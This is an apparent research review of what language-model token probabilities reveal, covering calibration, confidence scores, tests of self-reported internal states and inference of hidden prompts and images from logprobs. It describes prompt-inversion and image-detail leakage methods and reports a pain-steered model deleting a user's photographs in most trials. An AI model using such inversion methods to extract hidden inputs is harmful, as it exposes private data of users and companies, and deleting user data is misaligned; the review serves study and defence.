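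Each model's score is the average distance between its probabilities and the correct ones, with 0 for a perfect match. On the marble prompts, GPT-3.5 did best of the 12 chat models with 0.30, and GPT-4o scored 0.40. A rule that always gives 70% to the more common colour scores 0.15. On the number prompts, where the answer was a number from a short range, 11 of the 12 models did worse than a rule that puts all the probability on a single valid number.

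Training models to follow instructions usually moved probability from irrelevant words to the valid options, but then concentrated too much of it on one of them. On the marble prompts, it reduced entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, by 0.50 bits on average, a large drop given that the correct distributions averaged only 0.81 bits. The prompts for the chat models included an instruction to match the numbers in the text, so a misunderstanding of the task does not easily explain the result.

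Newer models have the same problem. Toney-Wails and Wails tested GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model on ten scenarios, including coin flips, roulette and playing cards. Both models gave only outcomes that were possible in each scenario, but neither model's probabilities matched the correct ones. Asking for a random or fair choice helped only sometimes. When the prompt called a die fair, the DeepSeek model's average probability for rolling a 4 rose from 0.30 to 0.59.

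The DeepSeek figures need some caution. The model answered 4 in all five runs of the first prompt, which would happen less than once in 400 tries if the average probability of a 4 really was 0.30. The API may have sampled from a sharper distribution than the one it reported. If so, the reported logprobs would not even describe the model's own behaviour. Comparing logprobs with counts from repeated runs is an easy way to detect this.

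*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 15 distributions and found that they did poorly at generating random numbers. According to the paper, developers usually avoid the problem by having the model write code that calls a random number generator. Using code is better whenever someone can write the distribution down.

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) showed in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* that training can reduce the problem. They fine-tuned 12 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS families on requests for one random number from a named distribution. One version of the method calculates a target probability for each token from the correct probabilities of all valid numbers. For a whole number drawn uniformly from 1 to 12 and written with one digit per token, a first digit of 1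 should have a probability of 4/12, because 1, 10, 11 and 12 all begin with it. After the 1, the end of the number and the digits 0, 1 and 2 should each have a probability of 1/4. The other version trains the model on many random draws from the distribution.

Both versions worked about equally well. The error on kinds of distribution left out of the training typically fell by a factor of two to four. Adjusting the original models' sampling temperature did not achieve this, because no single setting gave both valid numbers and a good fit. However, the training often made models worse at arithmetic word problems, and some of the smaller models lost ability more broadly.

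### Biases towards particular numbers

Some of the error comes from biases unrelated to the question. In experiments by Lovering and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini tended to choose the more common colour when the prompt listed white first, but the first colour listed when white came second. Llama 3.1 8B often chose whichever option came second. An evaluator can detect such biases by swapping the options and comparing the probabilities.

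How often a number appears in training text also seems to affect calibration. Lovering and colleagues counted numbers in a public collection of three trillion tokens. For models without instruction training, calibration on the marble prompts was worse when one of the two numbers was much more frequent than the other, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.71. For the GPT chat models, calibration was better in such cases, with correlations from −0.40 to −0.61. A correction based on frequency alone would therefore help some models and harm others.

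Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial model knows the exact distribution of numbers in its training data. In *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on numbers written in English words. They drew the numbers, which ranged from zero to two million, from distributions they had chosen, so they could compare what each model learned with the true distribution.

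The models learned an even distribution and a steadily rising one well. They also learned one in which probability rose and fell every ten numbers, since the last word of a number usually shows where it is in the cycle. No single word shows whether a number is divisible by three, and when the cycle was three numbers long, the models failed and gave all numbers about the same probability.

Even the models trained on a uniform distribution gave too much probability to numbers that often occur inside other numbers. "One" had the largest excess among the numbers up to ten and the multiples of ten below a hundred, and "one hundred" was also far too likely. Ranga and colleagues concluded that the models had not fully used the context in which these words appeared.

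The chain rule suggests how such an error could arise. Between zero and two million, 1,101,101 numbers begin with the word "one", and most of them begin with "one million". After writing "one", a model should therefore stop with a probability of about one in 1.1 million. If it stops once in 100,000 times instead, the number 1 becomes 11 times too likely, even though the probability of stopping is off by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

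These models had only about 6 million parameters and never saw digits, so the result does not show that a large model assigns too much probability to the digit 1. But the same arithmetic applies to models that write one digit per token. Before interpreting such a model's answers, a researcher can ask it for a number drawn evenly from the same range, in the same format, to get a rough idea of its preferences.

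### Predicting an answer or estimating a probability

In *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Wagner and Abend (2025) argue that much of this overconfidence comes from people reading the wrong number, not from a failure of the model. They argue that a model that predicts the best response should produce different token probabilities from one that estimates a distribution, even if both have the same information.

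On the wheel, a model that always answers 3 is right 70% of the time, while one that answers 3 in 70% of runs and 8 in 30% is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). To be right as often as possible, a model should therefore give the token 3 a probability of 1, and this would still be true if only six of the ten sectors were marked 3. The token probability of such a model contains no information about how likely its answer is to be true.

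Training moves models towards this kind of prediction. In pretraining, a model learns the distribution of text. Instruction training then uses examples of good responses, and reinforcement learning scores each response separately, which favours putting all the probability on the highest-scoring one. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, which preserves some of the spread.

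Using the pretrained model instead would not solve the problem, because text is a biased record of the world. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention a banana's colour when it is yellow. Token probabilities would match the probabilities of events only if the model had correct beliefs and chose its answers in proportion to them.

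The paper recommends asking the model for the probability itself. For the question "What is the chance that the wheel stops at 3?", the best answer is 70%, so accuracy and honesty about uncertainty no longer conflict. The abstract on the ICML site calls this "the only theoretically sound method", but the paper itself claims only that it is "a theoretically sound method" and allows an exception for a separate probability estimator trained for the purpose.

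Wagner and Abend concede that the probabilities models state are often poorly calibrated, and that listing a probability for every option is impractical when the answers are long. They claim that further training can fix stated probabilities without changing the model's objective. Their argument is a good reason not to read a token probability of 0.98 as a 98% chance of being right. But an answer with a probability of 0.98 may still be more likely to be right than one with 0.60, because real models are not perfect predictors. If they spread their probability more widely on questions they are likely to get wrong, their logprobs are still useful.

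### Logprobs as a practical confidence score

Kumaran (2026) tested this directly in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Four models answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, then rated their confidence in each answer. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

Logprobs separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. Their AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.80 across models and question sets, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for confidence stated as a number from 0 to 100. Once the logprobs were known, stated confidence added little information about correctness. Gemma 4 31B's stated confidence could hardly have added any, because it was 100 on more than 98% of the questions.

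Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer than whether the answer was correct. The AUROC for standing by the answer was on average 0.16 higher across all the tests, including those with reasoning models. For logprobs, the two AUROCs did not reliably differ.

These results fit Wagner and Abend's argument better than they first appear to. Kumaran rescaled the raw probabilities, using a temperature fitted to a separate set of questions, before treating them as chances of being right. The logprobs were therefore inputs to a small, separately trained estimator, which is close to the exception that Wagner and Abend allow. The answers were also single letters. The method should carry over to single-digit answers, but this needs to be tested, particularly if the model favours certain digits.

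The advantage disappeared for models that reason before answering. Stated confidence had the higher AUROC in four of the seven combinations of model and question set where Kumaran could compare the two scores. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a model gives an answer almost all the probability once its reasoning has mentioned it. For these models, stated confidence and agreement between repeated runs are both worth testing against known answers, and the logprob of the final digit should not be the default.

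### Where stated confidence comes from

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that a model's confidence rating is not simply its token probabilities converted into words. If it were, asking for the rating would add nothing to the logprobs. Their evidence comes mainly from the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B as it rated its answers to trivia questions.

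The first experiments tested where the model forms its confidence. Changing the activations at the line break just after the answer raised or lowered the model's later confidence rating, even though the model had not yet read the request for a rating. Copying the activations at that line break from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one also lowered the rating, while the question and answer stayed the same. Changing the activations that produced the first token of the answer had no such effect.

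Next, they blocked the flow of information between parts of the text. When the model could not access the question and answer while writing its rating, the rating changed no more often than in a control test. When it could not access the line break, about 21% of the ratings changed, roughly twice the control rate. The model seems to form a judgement as it finishes the answer, store it, and retrieve it when asked for a rating.

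That judgement overlaps only slightly with the token probabilities. Six logprob measures together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. But using more information did not make the rating more accurate. On the same trivia questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average logprob of the answer's tokens.

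In one version of the experiment, the model rated its confidence with a single digit from 0 to 9. Those ratings had a calibration error of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.68. An evaluator can also compute an expected rating from the probabilities of the ten digits. This number is finer than a single digit but not necessarily better calibrated, so it needs to be checked against known answers like any other confidence score.

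## Testing whether a rating reports the model's internal state

An evaluator can check a confidence rating against the right answers, but there is no answer key when researchers ask a language model, "How happy are you right now, from 0 to 9?" Some of these researchers study model welfare, meaning whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) notes that Anthropic's welfare assessments of its models include self-rated sentiment. Self-ratings also appeal to outsiders who want to monitor closed models, because they cannot read those models' activations.

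Martorell and Bianchi asked Llama 3.1 8B the happiness question during a conversation about moving house with few possessions. The model wrote 5, and the probabilities of the ten digits gave an expected rating of 5.29. The extra precision doesn't show that the rating reports the model's internal state. Training text contains many conversations in which people say how they are, so 5 may simply be a likely reply.

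A rating measures an internal state only if it rises and falls with that state as it was before the question. Changing the state must also change the rating. The rating must also track that state more closely than it tracks others. For example, a happiness rating should track happiness more closely than it tracks interest or focus.

A correlation between a rating and an internal state doesn't show that the rating depends on that state. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) uses the term "causal bypass" for a self-report that relies on signals correlated with its subject but causally unrelated to it. The paper describes training hundreds of models to report low-level signals, such as the activation of a single neuron. Ordinary training on correct reports led to causal bypass, but training on deliberately altered values made the reports more accurate,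 particularly on unfamiliar data.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, adds the condition that the model must not infer its state from its own earlier output. A model that has just written three cheerful paragraphs could rate itself as happy by reading them, but any outsider could give it the same rating that way.

### Comparing ratings with activations

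Martorell and Bianchi tested eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. Sixty covered everyday topics, and the other 40 were meant to bring out a particular state, such as boredom or distraction. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation, added one rating question to the copy and read the digit probabilities. The original conversation continued without the question, so earlier ratings could not influence later ones.

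The ratings covered wellbeing (from sad to happy), interest, focus and impulsivity. For an independent measure of each, Martorell and Bianchi built a probe. They had each model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions under two opposing instructions, such as to be happy and to be sad, and compared the average activations. The probe's direction $v$ and its score $s$ for a vector of activations $h$ are

$$v \propto \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{Var}^{+} + \mathrm{Var}^{-}\right)}, \qquad s = h \cdot v$$

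Here $\bar h^{+}$ and $\bar h^{-}$ are the average activations under the two instructions. Dividing each coordinate by its variance stops a few highly variable coordinates from dominating the direction.

Each of the 32 pairs of model and concept (eight models, four concepts) had its own probe, and the probes passed two checks. First, the researchers steered each model by adding the probe's direction to its activations. A separate judge model picked the response steered towards the named state in 63% to 97% of comparisons, depending on the pair. Second, they told the models in mid-conversation to respond in opposite ways, for example as happily or as sadly as possible. The probes' scores differed in the right direction for all 32 pairs, though one difference was not statistically significant.

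Over ten turns, wellbeing ratings rose by 0.70 points on average, while the probe moved 0.63 standard deviations towards sadness. Ratings of interest and focus also rose while their probe scores fell. Someone using the ratings to track a model's wellbeing would have seen an improvement where the probe showed a decline.

Martorell and Bianchi then removed these general trends and tested whether a higher probe score went with a higher rating within a conversation. They read the probe at several points.

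| Where they read the probe | Rating variance explained, significant positive pairs | Rating variance explained, all 32 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Over the response before the question | 2.0% (13 pairs) | 1.0% |
| At the start of the rating, after the question | 13.6% (19 pairs) | 8.4% |
| At the start of the next ordinary response | 1.5% (4 pairs) | 0.5% |

The middle column includes only the pairs with a significant positive association at that point, which inflates the averages. A share of 2.0% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14, and 13.6% to about 0.37. The difference was largest for Llama 3.1 8B's interest rating. The rating rose by 0.88 standard deviations for each standard deviation of the probe score when the probe was read after the question, but by only 0.11 when it was read before.

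Some association between the rating and a probe read after the question would be unsurprising even if the rating contained no information about the conversation, because the model computes the digit probabilities from the activations at that same position. The rating was supposed to describe the model's earlier state, and the association almost disappeared when the researchers read the probe before the question.

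The first version of the study reached a more hopeful conclusion. It mainly used Llama 3.2 3B and 40 conversations, and found rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 between the ratings and probe scores from before the question. The revised version, retitled *Don't Ask*, added models and conversations, rebuilt the probes and separated out the drift over turns. We can't tell which of these changes mattered most, but a correlation of 0.76 in one model wasn't enough to establish self-ratings as a general method.

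### How the question changes what it measures

Asking for a rating changes the activations, which is part of the problem. The happiness question and its counterparts moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the start of the model's next ordinary response. On average, the scores moved towards sadness, boredom, distraction and impulsiveness. Asking how long the last response was, or how happy the user seemed, had nearly the same effect.

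The rating question shifted the scores and also changed the order of the conversations, so a researcher could not correct the scores by adding back a constant. Scores at the start of two consecutive ordinary responses had average correlations of 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the concept. Scores after the rating question had correlations of only 0.00 to 0.17 with those at the next ordinary response. The question also reduced the spread of the scores, typically to a fifth of its usual size.

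This need not be a change of mood, because the models had switched from giving advice to writing a single digit, a different task from the prose used to build the probes. The earlier text still had some influence, since the correlation between ratings and probe scores after the question rose from 0.14 to 0.30 as the conversations grew longer.

Rewording the question in the past tense barely strengthened the relationship between the rating and the probe score. Martorell and Bianchi asked how happy the model had felt while writing its last response, which is the period the earlier probe reading covered. Across the four concepts, the rating still rose by at most 0.11 standard deviations for each standard deviation of the probe score.

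### What steering adds

Steering directly tests whether ratings depend on the activations, because it changes the activations while the text stays the same. It moved ratings in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 pairs and in the opposite direction in two. The wellbeing rating was 2.1 points higher on average with steering towards happiness than with steering towards sadness. For the other concepts, the difference was about one point.

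This is evidence of some causal access, because a rating based only on the topic of conversation would not change when the words are identical. However, adding any large vector can disturb a model's output, so Martorell and Bianchi repeated the test in two Llama models with 20 random directions of the same size. A probe direction with no special effect would have a 1 in 21 chance of moving the rating more than all 20 random ones, and a 1 in 42 chance of doing so in the predicted direction.

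The probe passed this test in four of eight cases. In Llama 3.2 1B, it changed the wellbeing rating by 5.17 points, while random directions changed it by at most 2.61. But it changed the same model's interest rating by only 0.70 points, while one random direction changed it by 3.83.

The timing of the steering matters even more. The researchers steered Llama 3.2 3B during the whole exchange, only during the conversation before the question, or only during the question and the start of the answer. The table shows how much the rating changed between steering towards the low end of each concept and steering towards the high end.

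| Concept | Whole exchange | Before the question | From the question on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

Steering only the model's last response shifted the probe score in that response by 9 to 16 times its normal standard deviation, but no rating changed by more than 0.05 points. The steering result is therefore compatible with the weak association before the question. In this model, the ratings depend on the activations while it reads the question and prepares its answer. Except for the focus rating, they hardly depend on the activations during the conversation they are supposed to describe.

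### Which state does the rating follow?

The ratings also failed the specificity test. A rating followed its own probe more closely than the other three in only 9 of the 32 pairs, when chance would give 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, the focus rating rose by 0.67 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in the wellbeing probe, but by only 0.03 for the same increase in the focus probe. Similarity between the probes explained little of this lack of specificity.

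A more sensitive comparison did find a slightly stronger link between ratings and their own probes than chance would produce. On average, the association with a rating's own probe was 0.08 weaker than the strongest other association, compared with 0.15 weaker when Martorell and Bianchi assigned the probes to concepts at random. This difference is enough to detect a relationship across many conversations, but not to interpret a single focus rating as a measure of focus.

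The model's self-ratings may partly reflect a general impression of the conversation. When a model rated its own wellbeing higher, it also tended to rate its interest (correlation 0.34) and focus (0.42) higher. Self-ratings also rose with the model's ratings of the user. Its self-ratings of focus correlated more strongly with its ratings of the user than with its ratings of "the assistant", even though the assistant was the model itself.

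All eight models ran in a compressed 4-bit format, every question followed the same template, and the models answered without reasoning first. The ratings could differ at full precision, with another wording or after a chain of reasoning. The probes are also imperfect because they come from responses written in a happy or sad manner, so they may capture tone as much as an internal state. A poor probe would hide a real association between the ratings and that state.

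Poor probes do not easily explain why the same probes matched the ratings better after the question, or why steering had so little effect before it. Within the Llama and Gemma families, the average association before the question did not increase significantly with model size. But the largest model had 27 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest current models.

### When researchers inject a state

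Nobody knows for certain what state a model is in during an ordinary conversation, so some researchers create the state themselves. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) used a direction that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other unpleasant states. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 32B answered 120 neutral tasks while this direction was active. They then had to choose what had changed: pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing.

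The experiment had three controls. In sham runs, Ferrara asked the same questions without applying any direction. Other runs used random directions, scaled to disrupt the output as much as the pain direction did. In a text-only condition, the model was given its own altered answer with no direction active. This last control was necessary because the pain direction made the models' writing self-deprecating, so the text alone could reveal the state.

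The models did not report the pain. Ferrara compared 108 combinations of emotion, wording and strength across the smaller models. In 106 of them, the model never named the right emotion with the state present in a trial where it failed to name it from the text alone. Qwen2.5 32B did not name pain in any of 2,880 steered trials.

The state was still present just before the report, when a probe could distinguish pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. The state also affected behaviour. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5 32B deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials when steered towards pain, in 16% to 29% when steered towards sadness, and in none without steering.

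In these reports the direction was off while the model read the question and answered it, so the result agrees with the finding that steering before the question barely moved self-ratings. Ferrara also left the direction on throughout. At about the strength used in earlier work on the pain direction, the models then named pain in at most 1.9% of reports.

At a higher steering strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of its self-reports. In a control, the steered model judged the tone of a neutral passage by someone else, and it named pain in 38.3% of trials. The steering had made it more likely to mention pain whatever the question was about, so the first figure doesn't show successful self-report. A rise in self-rated unhappiness under steering could have the same cause.

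The probabilities revealed slightly more about the injected state than the written answers did. Ferrara measured how much each injected state raised the log-probability of each of eleven lettered options. The matching option stood out in 27 of 180 conditions, all in Qwen2.5 7B or a fine-tuned version of it. The states in these conditions included joy, calm and thoughts of the ocean, but never pain or sadness. Ferrara's earlier *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) found a similar trace in Qwen2.5 7B. The model always gave the same yes-or-no answer when asked whether anything had changed, but it stated lower confidence after a real change, with an AUROC of 0.647.

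Models can learn to report such states. After a short training run, they correctly named the injected condition on every new task. But when Ferrara trained Qwen on some states and tested it on others, it named the untrained states correctly in at most 6% of trials with the same wording, and it always labeled sadness as pain. Accurate reports of the trained states therefore wouldn't justify trusting its reports of other states.

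These results make a model's answer "I feel nothing" weak evidence in a welfare assessment, because a model can give that answer while a pattern associated with pain is strongly active and changes its choices. None of these experiments addresses whether such a pattern involves any experience.

### Evidence that models can detect injected concepts

Larger models have done better on a related task. Lindsey told Claude models that someone might inject a "thought" into their activations, and asked whether they noticed one. When he injected a pattern derived from text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 described something related to loudness or shouting. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They noticed the injection before it could have shown in their text, so they could not have inferred it from reading their output.

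Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and notes that models may invent the other details in their reports. But the result shows that a self-report can depend on an internal state in a way that someone who sees only the text cannot reproduce. The Claude models, concepts and prompts differed from those in the pain study, so the results do not contradict each other.

Yes-or-no questions need particular care. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injections made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to answer "Yes" both when asked whether it detected a thought and when asked questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" A general shift towards agreement explained the whole effect.

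*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) avoided this bias by using digits as answers. The researchers gave the model nine numbered sentences and altered its internal state at one of them. They took the digit from 1 to 9 with the highest logit as the model's answer for which sentence was affected. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. OLMo 3 32B was right in 89.6% of trials when they made the change at the first layer, but in only 37.7% when they made it six layers later.

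The high score may require less self-knowledge than it seems. An early checkpoint of the model answered at chance, although a simple probe could already find the altered sentence 98.3% of the time. Even when the model had random weights, before training, a probe succeeded in 37.2% of trials. The injected vector was four times as long as a typical activation, and the network's structure carried traces of it forward. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model could find the altered sentence without any general ability to inspect its own computation.

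A model can also use numbers to report stable preferences rather than a passing state. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment with models fine-tuned to make choices using randomly set weights for different attributes. The weights these models reported correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices, while the original models' guesses had correlations near zero. The reports were informative, but the models may have retrieved facts about their preferences stored during fine-tuning rather than observed their decisions as they happened.

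### A test protocol

A researcher with access to a model's weights can combine these controls without much compute. Martorell and Bianchi estimate that their whole project took about 225 GPU hours on two workstations.

1. Choose the state to measure. Before collecting data, write down how strong the association with the rating must be, and how much larger than that of any other state.
2. Build probes for this state and several others. Choose their layers on one set of texts and test them on another. Then check that they still work inside conversations like those in the study.
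3. Generate conversations without rating questions. At each turn, add one question to a copy, record the probabilities of all ten digits and their total before rescaling, and discard the copy.
4. At the same points, ask about the length of the last response and the happiness of the user. Repeat the main question in other wordings and with the scale reversed, so that 0 means very happy. If the digits do not reverse as well, the model may simply favour certain digits. Replace the digits with letters or words in some runs, as *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) did for injected concepts.
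5. Read the probes over the last response, at the start of the rating and at the start of the next ordinary response. Remove the average for each turn before comparing them with the ratings. To estimate uncertainty, resample whole conversations, because turns in the same conversation are not independent.
6. Compare each rating with every probe, and shuffle the probes' labels to see how often the right one would come first by chance.
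7. Steer the model only before the question, then only from the question on. Include runs with no steering and at least 20 random directions that disrupt the output equally. If only the later steering works, the rating does not measure the earlier state.
8. Give the same text to an unsteered copy of the model and ask it to rate the assistant. The self-rating should follow the internal state more closely than this outside rating does. In the steered runs, also ask the steered model to rate a neutral passage by someone else, and subtract any change that appears there too.

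Each new model and concept needs its own test, because results varied widely even within one model family. If the model normally reasons before answering, the test should let it do so and should repeat the reasoning many times.

Someone with only API access can vary the wording, reverse the scale, ask control questions and have another model rate the same conversation. These checks can reveal problems with a rating, but they can't show that it reports the model's internal state, because a rating that stays the same across wordings may still come entirely from the text. A welfare assessment of a closed model can therefore report such ratings as descriptions of how the model answers, but only the developer, or someone the developer allows to read and change the activations, can test what they measure.

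## Measuring what the probabilities reveal about a hidden input

A model computes its digit probabilities from the whole prompt, including parts that the recipient of the answer may never see. A company can put private instructions or customer records before a user's question, and a program can send one person an answer about another person's photograph. If the answer comes with its probabilities, the recipient might infer something about the hidden text or image.

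The text of a short answer reveals little about a hidden input. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to hint at it, and asked for a story or a short joke. A second model then had to match a secret word to one of two texts. It was right up to 79% of the time with stories, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right only 46% to 55% of the time with short jokes, because the models told a few stock jokes whatever the secret was. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. But Holtzman and West looked only at the text, and identical jokes can have different token probabilities when the secrets differ.

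### How much a digit distribution can hold

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A single digit holds at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits on average, and it reaches that maximum only if all ten digits are equally common. If a model rates nearly every essay 7, each rating holds far less on average.

A digit distribution has ten probabilities that add up to 1, so nine of them can vary freely. How much information they can hold depends on their precision. Suppose an API rounds them to two decimals and keeps their sum at 1. There are about 4.26 trillion ways to divide 100 hundredths among ten digits, or 42 bits. A model that always gives one digit at least 0.99 can produce only 100 of these distributions, or 6.6 bits. Logprobs can hold more because they also distinguish between very small probabilities.

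These figures are upper limits, because the distribution reveals something about a hidden input only if it changes with that input. Suppose a hidden note describes an essay's author as either a student or a professor, and the model writes 7 in both cases. If the second most likely digit is 6 for the student and 8 for the professor, the probabilities reveal which author the note describes, even though the written digit does not.

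Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, found a large change of this kind. GPT-4.1 scored the same piece of creative writing with and without a few lines that called it a revision and gave an earlier score. Without those lines, the digit 5 had a probability of 0.926 and the digit 4 had 0.074. With them, the probability of 4 rose to 1.000. Changing the earlier score between 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9 made almost no difference. Someone who knew the usual probabilities for this text could therefore tell that the prompt contained an earlier score, but not what the score was.

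Kapetanovic and colleagues chose this text because the effect was strong. In similar tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, the probability of a 4 stayed the same to three decimal places. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) reports that numbers hidden in pictures also shifted the scores that vision-language models gave those pictures.

Noise limits how much of this information an observer can use. The same prompt can produce slightly different probabilities each time, because a graphics processor handles several requests together and the order of its calculations affects rounding. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts 50 times on four open models. About 90% of the probabilities they tracked varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, mostly because those probabilities were close to zero. About 1% varied by as much as 5 points. Probabilities between 0.1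 and 0.9 varied the most.

The logits varied by similar amounts at every probability. If one token's logit changes by a small amount $\delta$, its probability and logprob change by about

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta, \qquad \Delta \ln p \approx (1-p)\,\delta$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, a probability of 0.5 changes by 0.025 and a probability of 0.01 by only 0.001. But the logprob of the less likely digit changes by 0.099, about twice as much as the logprob of the more likely one. The logprobs of unlikely digits are therefore at least as noisy as those of likely ones, even though their probabilities barely change.

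An observer who can repeat a request can average out much of this noise, but one who sees only one answer cannot. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" for two weeks and found that its logprobs fluctuated around stable averages. In their tests on open models, the averages of ten requests were precise enough to detect very small changes to a model.

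### Image details in a yes-or-no answer

*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence that probabilities reveal more than the answer. The researchers tested three models that answer questions about images: Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B and LLaVA-7B. They asked each model whether a certain object was in an image and told it to reply in one word. They then tried to infer other facts about the image from the model's activations and logits.

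Some of the images were ordinary photographs. Others came from CLEVR, a collection of artificial scenes with three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders. The objects came in eight colours, two sizes and two materials. For each of 2,400 scenes, Fedzechkina and colleagues asked about every object present and an equal number of objects that were absent. They also made noisy and blurred copies of each scene.

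The researchers trained simple probes to predict each fact from the hidden states, from the tuned lens (a tool that turns the activations at each layer into provisional logits), and from different numbers of final logits. The hidden states were the richest source. To imitate a commercial API, the researchers kept only the 20 highest logits for each answer and replaced the rest with the lowest of those 20. They put all queries about a scene in the same part of the data, so the probes couldn't succeed by recognising scenes from their training.

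The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B when the object was in the scene. The scores are balanced accuracies, which give each colour, shape or size equal weight.

| What the probe used | Colour | Shape | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the best layer | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Final logits of about 70 tokens | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Provisional logits of two tokens at every layer | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
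| Top 20 logits, as from an API | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Final logits of all forms of "yes" and "no" | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Final logits of two tokens | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Chance | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

A written yes or no can split eight equally common colours into at most two groups, so the best possible guess from it would be right 25% of the time. Guesses from the simulated API data were right 48% of the time, so the extra accuracy must have come from the probabilities. With the same data, the probes reached 56% for LLaVA and 36% for Llama.

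Some of this information came from the question rather than the image. The questions always named the object's shape and often its colour, as in "yellow sphere". Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore compared details that the question mentioned with details that it left out. The probes predicted the mentioned details better, but they also predicted the omitted ones well from the complete logits of a fixed set of about 20 tokens. The paper doesn't make this comparison for the simulated API, so the 48% doesn't measure what the image alone revealed.

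A fixed set of tokens was much more useful than the 20 most likely tokens, which change from one answer to the next and so leave gaps in the data. The ten digits are also a fixed set. The closest comparison in the study is the set of all forms of "yes" and "no", such as "Yes" and "NO", which has 10 to 13 tokens. Those logits revealed the colour in 29% to 41% of cases, depending on the model. Digits might reveal more, since they differ from one another more than "Yes" differs from "YES", but the study did not test them.

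The probes did much worse on the background objects in the scene. From the top 20 logits, they predicted these objects' colours, sizes, materials and shapes with accuracies of 0.50 to 0.57, where chance was 0.50. From the hidden states, they reached 0.56 to 0.87. Their estimates of the number of background objects were off by about 1.5 with the top 20 logits and 0.6 to 0.7 with the hidden states, compared with 2.0 for a baseline guess.

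The same happened with ordinary photographs. The researchers asked the model about another object and tested whether the logits revealed if a person was in the picture. The accuracy was 0.58 to 0.62 with the top 20 logits, and 0.50 or 0.51, no better than guessing, with the logits for all forms of "yes" and "no". Using several hundred logits raised it to about 0.9, nearly as high as with the hidden states. The output therefore contained clear information about whether a person was present, but mostly in the logits of tokens that could not answer the question.

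Facts that affected the answer were easier to recover. Adding noise to an image often changed the model's answer from yes to no, and the top 20 logits revealed much about the amount of noise. In the CLEVR scenes, probes estimated the amount from these logits with a mean squared error of 0.08 to 0.21, depending on the model, compared with 1.00 for a baseline guess and 0.01 with the hidden states. If digits behave similarly, their probabilities are more likely to reveal hidden information that influences a rating than information that doesn't.

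Training the probes did not take many queries. On two of the CLEVR tasks, they beat chance with about 100 training examples, even with only the top 20 logits, and their accuracy levelled off at around 5,000 examples. An observer could collect these examples using their own images, then apply the probe to a single answer about someone else's image, if they knew which model gave the answer and roughly what the question was.

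### Reconstructing a hidden prompt

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) were the first to try to recover the entire text of a prompt from next-token probabilities. They collected about 2.3 million prompts, ran them through Llama 2 7B and, for every prompt, recorded the probability of each of the 32,000 possible next tokens. Then they trained a second language model to reconstruct the prompt from those probabilities.

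Recovering a hidden input from the probabilities works because they contain traces of words that barely matter for the next token. To show this, Morris and colleagues replaced one word near the start of a Wikipedia passage with a synonym. The change had almost no effect on the most likely next tokens later in the passage, but it still slightly changed the probabilities across the rest of the vocabulary.

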